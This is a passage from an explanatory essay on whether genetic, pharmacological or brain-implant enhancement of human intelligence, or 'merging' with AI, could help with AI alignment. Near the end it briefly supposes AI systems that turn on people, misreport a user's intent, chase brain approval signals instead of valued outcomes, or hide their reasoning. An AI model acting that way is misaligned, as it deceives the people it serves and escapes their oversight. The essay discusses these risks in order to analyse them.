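Even if selection raises IQ by an average of 7 points, it can still often pick the wrong embryo. If the IQs of siblings have a standard deviation of about 11 points and the Nucleus figures are correct, the embryo with the higher score would be the more intelligent of two about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. A week before the Nucleus launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that the company stop implying it could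 accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening was "nascent and unproven" and that doctors should not yet use it on patients.

Nobody has yet compared the adult IQs of selected children with those of their siblings, because the first child born after polygenic screening, Aurea, was born in 2020. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that there were hundreds of such children by 2025 and that parents paid $50,000 to $200,000 for a full cycle. It will be years before the predictions can be checked, and even then the gain may be hard to detect among families this rich.

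### Getting beyond one lucky embryo

Embryo selection gives so little because every embryo has a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants that nearly cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and that each is exactly as common as its alternative. People would carry 10,000 helpful copies on average, with a standard deviation of 71. The living person with the most would have about 10,450, and someone with all 20,000 would be 141 standard deviations above the mean. Hardly any of the possible combinations have ever existed. Intelligence would surely stop rising long before that extreme, but the size of the range is why geneticists do not consider a gain of several standard deviations absurd.

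With in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), which makes eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells, such as skin or blood, a couple could have hundreds of embryos to choose from without further surgery. By the formula, the best of 500 would gain about 14 IQ points if the Nucleus score is as good as the company says. IVG on its own would therefore add about one standard deviation at most, which is a lot for a family but far less than the alignment plans need.

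Selecting chromosomes would be much more powerful than selecting embryos. Each parent has two copies of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each, after some shuffling between the copies, so an embryo is roughly the result of 46 coin tosses. Chromosome selection would choose the better copy each time, rather than the best embryo from several sets of tosses. If all chromosomes matter equally, the expected gain is √46 × √(2/π), or 5.4 sibling standard deviations, against 1.54 for the best of ten embryos. A couple would need about 20 million embryos to match that with embryo selection. At a correlation of 0.44, the gain comes to 25 IQ points, and Branwen estimates about 30. But laboratories destroy a sperm when they read its DNA, and nobody can yet assemble a chosen set of chromosomes into a healthy human embryo.

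The most ambitious kind of selection is iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first proposed in 2009. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) describes how it would work. Scientists would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into sperm and eggs in six months or less, and cross these to make new embryos. They would repeat these steps until the genetic changes had accumulated, and a pregnancy would begin only after the last round. Ten generations might take a few years.

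Shulman and Bostrom calculated the gains for a predictor much better than any that exists. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they used a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, or a score that explains half the variation in IQ. The table's other columns rescale their results to weaker scores.

| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom (*r* ≈ 0.71) | *r* = 0.44 | *r* = 0.3 |
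|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| Five rounds of best of 10 | under 65 | under 40 | under 28 |
| Ten rounds of best of 10 | under 130 | under 81 | under 55 |

No single round of selection reaches 30 points, even with the best score in the table and a thousand embryos. Repeated selection could pass 30 with the scores companies claim today, but 105 points would take either a much better score or many more rounds. This is why *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, suggested that iterated selection might be the only enhancement technology besides whole brain emulation strong enough to affect the outcome with AI.

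The figures for several rounds are upper limits because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds. The score would also become less accurate, because many of its variants don't affect intelligence themselves but lie near others that do, and recombination separates some of them in each round. Cattle breeders can correct for this by measuring the new calves, but someone running ten generations in a dish could not, because the intermediate generations would never grow into people whose intelligence could be measured.

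Shulman and Bostrom add that the children would be less related to their parents than usual, and more related to one another. To avoid harm from inbreeding, the project would need many donors, or would have to use much of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. Branwen guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

Cloning would not require a score. Branwen thinks cloning the most intelligent donor available could raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations in one step, even after allowing for the part of the donor's intelligence that came from luck and upbringing. But most people find the idea repugnant, many countries forbid it, and a clone's expected intelligence would be no higher than the donor's.

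### Rewriting the embryo's DNA

Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it is not limited to the variants the parents carry. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of changing many variants in an embryo at once. In their model, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and five would lower "bad" cholesterol by five standard deviations. They did not model intelligence, though they think such editing could conceivably change it on a large scale one day.

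Cholesterol is an unusually favorable example for gene editing, because a few uncommon variants protect strongly and most people lack them. For blood pressure and blood sugar, ten edits moved the trait by only about one standard deviation. Intelligence would probably be even harder to change. If changing one copy of a variant adds at most 0.15 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take at least 200 changes, and a gain of 105 points would take at least 700.

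Editing also requires better genetic knowledge than selection. The scores used for selection can include a variant that is only near the causal one, because the two are usually inherited together. Editing the nearby variant would have no effect or an unwanted one. For most associations, researchers do not yet know which variant is the cause. If half of the edited variants were the wrong ones, about half of the expected IQ gain would disappear.

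Editing tools also sometimes damage DNA by cutting it in the wrong place, and the risk grows with the number of edits. Visscher and colleagues found that edited people would be substantially less healthy or fertile if unintended edits were common (a probability of 20% or more) and each did even modest harm. They describe the barriers to precise editing at many sites as formidable, but they think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants could become technically possible in about 30 years. Engineered systems can already make dozens of separate edits in cells.

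### What laboratories have done, and what the law allows

The technique of making eggs from other cells is far more advanced in mice than in humans. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues in Japan turned skin cells from adult mice into eggs, fertilised them and bred fertile pups. In 2023 Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice, and seven of 630 embryos became pups.

A group at Oregon Health & Science University reported in 2025 that it had made 82 human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and inducing them to discard about half of their chromosomes. About 9% grew for six days after fertilisation, and all had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it would not supply the hundreds of eggs that mass selection needs. Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to make eggs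 from blood cells. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm by 2033.

The chemical marks that switch genes on and off are harder to get right than the DNA itself. A skin cell and an egg have the same genes but very different marks, and an embryo with the wrong marks may die or develop badly. Iterated selection would require scientists to reset the marks correctly in every round. A fault that harms one embryo in fifty might be tolerable in mouse experiments but would be unacceptable in children.

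Gene-edited children have already been born, but only with changes to a single gene. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them immune to HIV. He had broken national rules and basic standards of consent, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Editing that patients cannot pass on to their children has been more successful. British and American regulators have approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells.

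The law treats selection and editing differently. American companies can sell intelligence scores for embryos, and the advertising watchdog can only make recommendations. Many other countries, including Britain, let clinics test embryos only to prevent serious disease, which rules out selecting for IQ. Britain also forbids doctors to implant an edited embryo, and China made doing so a crime after the He case. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly used spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do it. A government that wanted strong enhancement would have to change these laws as well as pay for the research. Public opinion can shift, though. Shulman and Bostrom point out that approval of IVF rose sharply after the first healthy IVF baby was born in 1978.

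### Why a gain of 100 points might not appear

Every large estimate above extrapolates a linear relationship far beyond the data. At a correlation of 0.44, raising IQ by seven standard deviations means raising the polygenic score by 16 standard deviations. Nucleus trained its score on data from about 500,000 people. In a normal distribution, a sample that size would include about 16 people more than four standard deviations above the mean, and probably nobody above five. The Biobank's reasoning test also has only 13 questions and lasts two minutes, so it cannot distinguish very bright people from extraordinary ones. Researchers have learned which variants separate ordinary people from fairly clever ones, and have to hope that the same variants would raise intelligence beyond Einstein's.

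The relationship might stop being linear because of interactions between genes. Two variants that each help alone might help no more together than one does, or might do harm. Visscher and colleagues say that most genetic variation seems to be additive, meaning that the effects of variants add up, in both human studies and animal breeding experiments. But if two variants are both rare, almost nobody has both, so researchers would not have detected a bad combination. Long programmes of selection would produce many such combinations.

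Animal breeding is somewhat encouraging because it shows that selection can move a trait far outside its ancestral range. Breeders have more than quadrupled the weight of an eight-week-old meat chicken since the 1950s. However, these chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, which breeders discovered by raising enormous numbers of birds.

Raising intelligence genetically could also change other traits, because most variants affect several traits at once, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Gusev collects estimates of how far the genetic influences on IQ overlap with those on other traits. The genetic correlation is 0.21 with autism and −0.25 with conscientiousness. These correlations hardly matter for a gain of five IQ points. But if a programme raised the genetic component of IQ by ten standard deviations and did nothing to offset side effects, a correlation of −0.25 would lower the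 genetic component of conscientiousness by 2.5 standard deviations, and the resulting researchers might be brilliant but unable to finish their work.

The usual reply is to select on many traits together. Branwen argues that this gives larger and safer gains, and that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to be associated with less disease. In comparisons within families, Herasight found no substantial harmful side effects of a high score. Both points are fair for small changes but less reassuring for large ones, because selection can only protect traits that somebody has measured, and every extra trait leaves less selection for intelligence.

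Scientists also do not fully understand what the scores measure. Gusev reports that Young and colleagues (2022) found that variants which raise a person's own cognitive score tend to go with lower scores in children whose parents carry the variants but did not pass them on (correlation −0.59). Gusev doubts that the same variants really help a child and make people worse parents, and suspects an unidentified error. Until someone finds it, it seems premature to be confident about ten rounds of selection on such scores.

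A more general objection is called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose artificial boost in intelligence does not last. If a simple change to the brain would make people much smarter without any drawback, and smarter people had more surviving children, natural selection should already have spread it. Any easy improvement must therefore have a drawback or be one that evolution could not have produced. Visscher and colleagues formulated this objection mathematically for traits in which people near the average do better than those at either extreme, which is true of many traits. They found that a large genetic change in such a trait can greatly reduce survival or fertility.

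There are good reasons to think evolution has left room to raise intelligence. Some disadvantages that mattered to our ancestors no longer do. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but rich countries have plenty of food and can perform caesareans. Natural selection also favors having children rather than solving hard mathematics problems, so a genetic change could make people much better at mathematics and still be selected against because they have fewer children. And selection is slow and weak where effects are small. A variant that changes IQ by a tenth of a point barely affects how many children anyone has, and new harmful mutations keep arising, so every population carries thousands of slightly harmful variants that selection has not removed.

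The last reply is the strongest one for genetic enhancement, because removing many small defects does not require designing something better than evolution did. Algernon's law is therefore a better argument against a miracle drug than against choosing among variants that healthy people already carry. But the reply supports only part of the proposed increase. Someone with unusually few harmful variants could have been born without intervention, and there are living people three or four standard deviations above average to study. There is nobody at seven, so parents would have no examples from which to judge the risks to a child's health or sanity.

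## Raising intelligence in adult brains

A child conceived with the help of embryo selection in late 2026 would turn 25 in 2052. A treatment for adults would avoid that wait and could begin with volunteers who already know alignment research and can consent to the risks. But nobody has yet made a healthy adult much more intelligent, and an adult brain is much harder to change than an embryo. It has roughly 200 billion cells, a barrier keeps most large molecules out, and most of its wiring is already in place.

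### Editing the DNA of brain cells

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (Denecke and Korpan, 2023) proposes changing hundreds or thousands of intelligence-linked genetic variants in the brain cells of living people. Denecke and Korpan, who posted it under the names GeneSmith and kman, hoped to make alignment researchers smarter before AGI arrives.

Denecke and Korpan's plan depends on tools that are less likely to kill cells than the original CRISPR system. That system uses a strand of guide RNA to find a matching stretch of DNA and then cuts both strands, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut so badly that it dies. Base editors, which David Liu's laboratory introduced in 2016, chemically change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Denecke and Korpan report that base editors make the intended edit at least 60 times as often as the original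 system, with 92% fewer edits in the wrong place. Prime editors, a later tool from the same laboratory, cut one strand and copy in new letters from a template attached to the guide.

Doctors would deliver the editors as mRNA inside lipid nanoparticles, the tiny bubbles of fat used in some COVID vaccines. Each brain cell would follow the mRNA's instructions to build its own editor. Most nanoparticles in the bloodstream get stuck in the liver. To help the others cross into the brain, Denecke and Korpan would coat them with angiopep-2, a molecule that binds to a receptor LDL cholesterol uses to get in. Other researchers had used this coating to carry chemotherapy drugs into glial cells, the brain's support cells, so it might need changes before it worked for neurons.

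To estimate the gain, Denecke and Korpan start with what the same edits would do in an embryo and apply a series of discounts. They assume that half of the edits succeed in an average cell, that a variant has half its usual effect if someone changes it in adulthood, that editors can reach 90% of the variants, that 98% of variants lie in regions safe to edit, and that mistakes cost 5% of the benefit. The share of the embryo effect that survives is

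0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

In 2023, edits chosen using public genetic data could have added at most about 30 IQ points if made in an embryo, and therefore about 6 if made in an adult. Denecke and Korpan thought that 2,500 edits, chosen using data on three million people, could plausibly add more than 100 points in an adult.

The estimate depends on a guess that a variant keeps half its effect in adults. Some genes act almost entirely before birth. Activity of the gene DCX, which is involved in the migration of young neurons, peaks in the second trimester of pregnancy and falls about eightyfold by age 27. Denecke and Korpan reply that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and that the genes involved in synapses, the connections between neurons, stay active throughout life. But a gene can be active in adults and still have had most of its effect on intelligence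 in childhood, when it influenced which connections formed. A sceptic replying to GeneSmith suggests that perhaps 1% to 20% of the effect would remain, which would reduce the estimated gain from 100 points to between 2 and 40.

The number of edits is another obstacle. Denecke and Korpan could find no more than 31 edits made at once in a human cell with base editors, and 3 with prime editors, in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. At 31 per treatment, 2,500 edits would take 81 treatments. The immune system may start to attack the editor, which derives from a bacterial protein, and it is even more likely to attack the viruses that doctors could use instead of nanoparticles. Each cell would also end up with a different set of edits. Denecke and Korpan point out that a neuron in a 45-year-old already has about 1,500 random mutations and usually works. But the edits, unlike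 those mutations, would be concentrated in or near the stretches of DNA that matter.

Medicine has made progress on the easier parts. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, three doses of a base editor in lipid nanoparticles to treat a dangerous metabolic disease, which suggests that repeat treatments are possible. But they corrected only one gene, in the liver, where nanoparticles go anyway. The manager of a laboratory that engineers immune cells told GeneSmith, in a comment on *significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing*, that choosing and making the edits is relatively easy but delivering them inside a living body is hard. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's overview gives an optimistic estimate that the method could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations. That would count as strong enhancement, but it is less than half of what he thinks alignment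 requires.

### Adding new neurons

Benson-Tilsen also considers growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and implanting them in someone's brain, on the theory that more brain tissue could do more computing. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 100 million would add about 0.6%, although a surgeon could place them all in regions that matter for reasoning.

Surgeons have already implanted neurons in people with Parkinson's disease, who lose the cells that make the chemical dopamine. In 2025 Viviane Tabar's team in New York and Jun Takahashi's team in Kyoto reported trials in which a total of 19 patients received dopamine neurons grown from stem cells. The cells survived and caused no serious side effects, and several patients moved better, although neither trial had a placebo group. These grafts can help by releasing dopamine in roughly the right place, whereas neurons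 meant to improve reasoning would have to connect to the right cells among billions.

Even dopamine grafts can cause harm. In an American trial published in 2001, about 15% of the patients who received fetal tissue later developed severe involuntary movements. A commenter on Tsvi's overview, who had spent several years researching adult enhancement, considers wiring the main obstacle. The new connections people grow after an injury are sometimes worse than the original damage, and the commenter thinks misconnected neurons are a bigger problem than missing ones. Young brains absorb new cells better, which is why Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford used newborn rats when it grew human brain tissue inside rats in 2022.

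Another commenter suggested transplanting astrocytes, which are glial cells that support neurons and do not need precise long-range wiring. A mouse experiment supports this idea. In 2013 Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that mice with human glial cells in their brains learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice. However, the researchers had implanted the cells at birth. The mice also received astrocytes larger and more complex than their own, while a human recipient would get more of the kind he already has.

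### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Many healthy people already take stimulants to help them work. These drugs raise levels of brain chemicals that affect alertness and attention. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled 47 studies comparing stimulants with a placebo in people who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no detectable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 would be about three points, but the studies mostly tested memory, attention and self-control. The benefit presumably ends when the drug wears off.

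Stimulants may not help with harder problems. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people puzzles that involved choosing the most valuable set of items to fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. People spent longer and tried more moves on methylphenidate, modafinil or amphetamine than on a placebo, but their solutions were worse. Those who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The study was small, but the decline among stronger performers is a concern for any programme that would give these drugs to exceptional researchers.

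The most studied form of electrical stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses. But in studies of language and mathematics, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2018) found an average gain of 0.21 standard deviations when people received the current during a test, and 0.71 when they received it while learning. The gain during learning would be remarkable if it held up, but small studies with exciting results are more likely to get published. Medina and Cason (2017) examined the pattern of published results on cognition and working memory in healthy people and found no good evidence of a real effect.

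Benson-Tilsen is more interested in drugs that nobody has found yet. A single hormone can switch on a large, coordinated programme in the body, and he wonders whether a few signals could give adults back a child's ability to learn. A small 2013 trial hints at this. Men who took valproate, an epilepsy drug, became better at learning to name musical notes by ear, a skill people usually acquire only in childhood. But a drug cannot bring back long-range connections that the brain has already removed. Benson-Tilsen also says he has not looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

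### How a brain-computer interface works

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. An electrode close to the neuron detects the spike, and a chip counts the spikes on each electrode many times a second. In the simplest systems, software called a decoder turns these counts into movement using a formula such as

*v* = *Wx* + *b*

where *x* is the list of spike counts, *v* is the intended speed and direction of a cursor, and *W* and *b* are numbers that the decoder learns. To learn them, it needs examples. A paralysed person tries to move his hand towards a target on the screen, and the software records which spikes accompany which attempted movement. This works because the region that controls movement stays active even when its signals no longer reach the muscles.

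Electrodes shift slightly and the recorded signals change, so the formula gradually becomes less accurate and the user has to repeat the exercise. Neuralink, the brain-implant company Elon Musk co-founded, has used more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants to train a model that copes better with this drift. Neuralink says that some users now spend ten minutes a week on calibration instead of ten minutes a day. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) notes that these are the company's own data and that the results are not directly comparable with those of other laboratories.

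Speech decoders use the same signals to estimate which speech sounds a patient is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words. The language model can correct many mistakes using information about which words tend to follow others. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model rather than from a clearer signal.

### What the trials have found

In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant in people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026). Companies use pivotal trials to support applications to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) adds that more than 30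 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then, and that the implant remains experimental.

The implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* describes how threads slipped out of the brain of the first human participant, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks of his surgery in 2024. This slowed his control of the cursor until engineers adjusted the software. Musk later said that only 10% to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. About 400 worked in the second participant. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which summarises the company's announcements, reports that changes to the procedure then improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. As of January 2026, Neuralink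 claimed there had been no serious adverse events related to the device.

A group at the University of California, Davis has a better result for speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one patient, Casey Harrell, used his implant independently every day for two years and was able to work full time. The group had reported in 2024 that he could communicate at about 32 words a minute with 256 electrodes. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. His implant is part of the long-running BrainGate trial, whose researchers published a safety review of 14 earlier participants in 2023. They counted 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, but no brain infections and no permanent increase in disability.

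| Group | People | Electrodes per person | Best reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | more than 30 | 1,024 | 11.32 bits per second with a cursor; typing at up to 40 words a minute |
| UC Davis | 1 in the 2026 report | 256 | 99% accurate speech |
| Paradromics | 1 brief surgical test | 421 | over 200 bits per second, before human trials |

The last row comes from Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, which describes putting the company's device into a volunteer during epilepsy surgery and removing it within ten minutes. The device's speed record comes from pre-clinical tests and doesn't measure how fast a person could use it.

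Neuralink's cursor record may be the first case of an implant exceeding normal human ability at anything. In the usual test, the user clicks on one target after another in a grid of *N* squares. Each correct click counts as log₂(*N* − 1) bits, and errors are subtracted from the score. On a 30-by-30 grid a click is worth 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits per second would be about 69 correct clicks a minute. Neuralink gives the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse as 8 to 10 bits per second and says that its record beats most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat (2026), in a Kannada-language report, notes that nobody has checked this comparison independently. Even if the comparison is right, it shows only that the implant has made someone unusually quick with a cursor. No trial has shown that an implant raises general intelligence, and neither Neuralink nor the UC Davis group set out to test whether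 theirs does.

### Could an implant improve thinking?

In *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt 2022), Benson-Tilsen mostly concludes that a direct link to a computer would add little to a healthy brain. Feeding words straight into the brain would probably be much like listening to an audiobook. An extra sense of direction would be fun but not worth brain surgery. He is more hopeful about letting people adjust a calculation as fast as they can think of changes while watching the results, which might make new kinds of reasoning practical. The University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* contains the obvious objection to all such schemes, which is that a chess player who wants a computer's help can look at the moves it recommends without having the computer in his head.

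Benson-Tilsen thinks the basic difficulty is that programmers do not know what calculations would help a brain think. He would rather connect distant regions of the brain to each other. Some electrodes would detect when neurons fire in one region, and others would stimulate neurons in another. The brain might learn to use these links as it uses its natural ones. Long-range wiring makes up more than half of the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, and natural wires that carry signals quickly are thick, so some useful connections may not have evolved because the skull had no room for them.

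The main problem is scale. The bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain has over 200 million connections. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major improvement in problem-solving would need more than a million new ones, about as many as the electrodes in a thousand Neuralink implants. He suggests that tens of thousands might be enough to change how someone thinks if they joined regions that have almost no direct connection. For example, sending signals from the frontal cortex to the visual system might let a person "see" patterns in his own thoughts. That is closer to what engineers can build, but much more speculative.

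Inserting electrodes also kills neurons. If each of a million connections destroyed ten neurons, the total would be ten million, or 0.06% of the cortex, which is about as many as people lose in four months of normal ageing. That total is not alarming in itself, but the losses would be concentrated in the regions the surgeon was trying to improve, along with bleeding and inflammation. Artificial links may also work less well than natural ones, because neurons adjust their connections using chemical feedback that electrodes do not carry.

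Rajesh Rao, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, has proposed "brain co-processors", in which an artificial neural network reads signals from one part of the brain and stimulates another. The network would learn what to compute by trial and error while the brain adapted to it, which gives researchers who favour brain interfaces a good reply to the claim that nobody knows what to program.

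In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that a simpler device improved short-term memory by about 35% in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. The researchers recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful memories in each patient, then used a model of those patterns to stimulate the hippocampus during a memory task. The result is the most encouraging evidence that implants could improve thinking, but epilepsy often damages memory, so the device may have restored lost memory rather than improved on a healthy person's.

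Some commenters on Benson-Tilsen's overview think he underrates interfaces. One suggested keeping extra brain tissue alive in a laboratory and connecting it to a person through electrodes, which would avoid most of the surgery a graft requires and let researchers replace tissue that did not help. Benson-Tilsen also considers a version of this, but nobody yet knows how to grow tissue that could contribute to human thought.

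### Why each experiment teaches so little

Benson-Tilsen prefers genetic methods mainly because researchers can learn from natural variation. Billions of people carry different combinations of genetic variants, and researchers can compare their DNA with their test scores without knowing how any variant works. There is no similar natural variation to study for adult methods such as implanting a thousand electrodes or grafting young neurons into the frontal cortex. Researchers would have to invent a treatment, try it on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year to get one data point on whether it raises intelligence.

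Several things would slow down efforts to raise intelligence in adult brains. Each new implant or cell treatment takes months or years to develop. Even if a treatment worked, a volunteer might need years to learn new ways of thinking. Volunteers' test scores would also rise with practice, which would make it harder to tell whether the treatment had worked. Researchers can check a treatment's safety in animals, but they have no good way to measure whether it makes an animal more intelligent in a sense that carries over to humans.

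This argument is strong about finding a treatment but weaker about recognising a good one. A trial needs very roughly 16/*d*² people per group to reliably detect an effect of *d* standard deviations. For an effect the size of methylphenidate's, that means several hundred people per group. A treatment that raised intelligence by two standard deviations would show up clearly with about half a dozen per group. Researchers looking for strong enhancement could test many ideas on a few volunteers each and drop those that had no large effect, provided that enough people were willing to undergo brain surgery for a treatment that would probably fail.

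Researchers can also switch interfaces on and off, which they can't do with genes or grafts. Hampson's team could compare the same patient with and without stimulation over many trials in a single session. These comparisons let researchers improve a device quickly if its benefits appear at once, as they did for memory. They would not help much with the kind of implant Benson-Tilsen has in mind, which might do nothing until the brain had spent months learning to use it.

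## Whether merging with AI removes the problem

Elon Musk wants people to use brain implants to merge with AI, which he expects to become far more capable than humans whatever they do. His case does not depend on making anyone more intelligent. In this debate, merging means coupling a human brain to an AI system so closely that the two act as one agent. If it worked, there would be no separate machine to align with human wishes.

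### The case for joining the machines

Musk explained his reasoning to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). He argues that people communicate so slowly, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs, that a much faster AI would gain little from consulting them and would go its own way. Musk thinks an AI is more likely to turn on us the more separate it is, and that a much faster connection between brain and AI would make it part of the person. He describes it as a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system, which produces emotions and appetites, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". He expects them to feel the same way about the AI layer, so that when it solved a problem, they would think they had solved it themselves.

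The comparison with the limbic system is the best part of the argument for merging. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives. So a more intelligent system already serves a simpler one, and nobody had to write down the simpler system's goals. Musk hopes that AI would serve the cortex in the same way.

Musk also told Urban that one Superman with the personality of Hitler would be a disaster, but a planet full of Supermen could keep one another in check. He imagines billions of human-AI pairs making decisions together, and in Axios' *Elon Musk* he says he wants to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. Spreading AI this widely might help stop people from seizing power with AI that obeys them. It offers less protection against misaligned AI, because a few companies would probably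 supply the AI for all those brains, and every copy of a model would share its faults.

Sam Altman argues in *The Merge* that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight. He would prefer a single team whose members care about one another, so he considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise he expects humanity to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one. He thinks the merge has already begun, with phones and social media, and that it could end in electrodes or in close friendship with a chatbot. In 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

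Social media is an awkward example for Altman, because people have coupled themselves quite tightly to this software and it has a good deal of influence over what they do. He admits that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, and that he became badly addicted to the internet before making an effort to stop.

When Urban pointed out that computers would still think far faster than people with implants, Musk replied, "Does it solve all problems? No." He claimed only that implants were a step in the right direction, and added that ending up as the AI's house cat would be a good outcome.

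### What Neuralink and Merge Labs are trying to build

Neuralink's long-term aim has not changed much. According to Verdict, Musk said in 2019 that even harmless AI would leave humans behind, but that a fast enough interface would let them "go along for the ride". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes Neuralink's vision as symbiosis with AI, though the company's trials so far are medical.

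Altman has co-founded a Neuralink rival, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Merge wants to reach far more neurons than Neuralink does without pushing anything into the brain. The founders want to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to see with ultrasound, which can penetrate several centimetres and pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. Adding them would presumably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The founders plan to start with patients and later sell to the public, but co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

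Blania told Core Memory that such a device is as important as AGI itself, because it would help people understand more and make the technology meaningful to them. He hopes to help people benefit from AGI rather than to keep it under control. OpenAI did not mention alignment when it announced the investment, but it did say that these interfaces would need AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. An AI system would therefore sit between the brain and the machine, and the person would control the machine only as far as that system inferred their intent correctly and reported it honestly.

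### Four things "merging" could mean

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging with AI would make it safe and could not find one. One difficulty is that people use "merging" to mean at least four different arrangements.

The least ambitious form of merging is faster use of an AI tool. Губайловский reports in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* that in 2026 Neuralink showed a trial participant who had lost his speech calling up the AI agent Grok by thought and giving it a task. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. This is a great benefit to him, but it has no effect on Grok's goals, which depend on how its developers trained it, as they would if he used a keyboard. Vance, in *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient for LIFE magazine, writes of AI "fused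 right into his brain", which overstates what the implant does, since it lets him move a cursor.

Merging could also mean using human judgements as a training signal. The AI would show someone a range of possible outcomes, the implant would read how much he liked each one, and the AI would look for ways to bring about his favourites. The connected person might also be able to follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it was hiding something. The training would give the AI the right goals only if the implant read the person accurately, the person judged well, and the AI learned to pursue the outcomes he valued rather than the brain signals that showed his approval.

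A third possibility is for human thought to replace part of the AI system. niplav suggests that a person could do the long-term planning and leave the short-term steps to the machine, or do all the thinking about other people so that the machine never learned to model them. The argument for safety is that the most dangerous abilities would stay with humans. The system's long-term goals would be the human planner's goals, as long as the rest of the system did not learn to plan for itself. That is hard to guarantee, because doing a complicated step well usually takes some planning, and developers would be tempted to let the machine do more of it.

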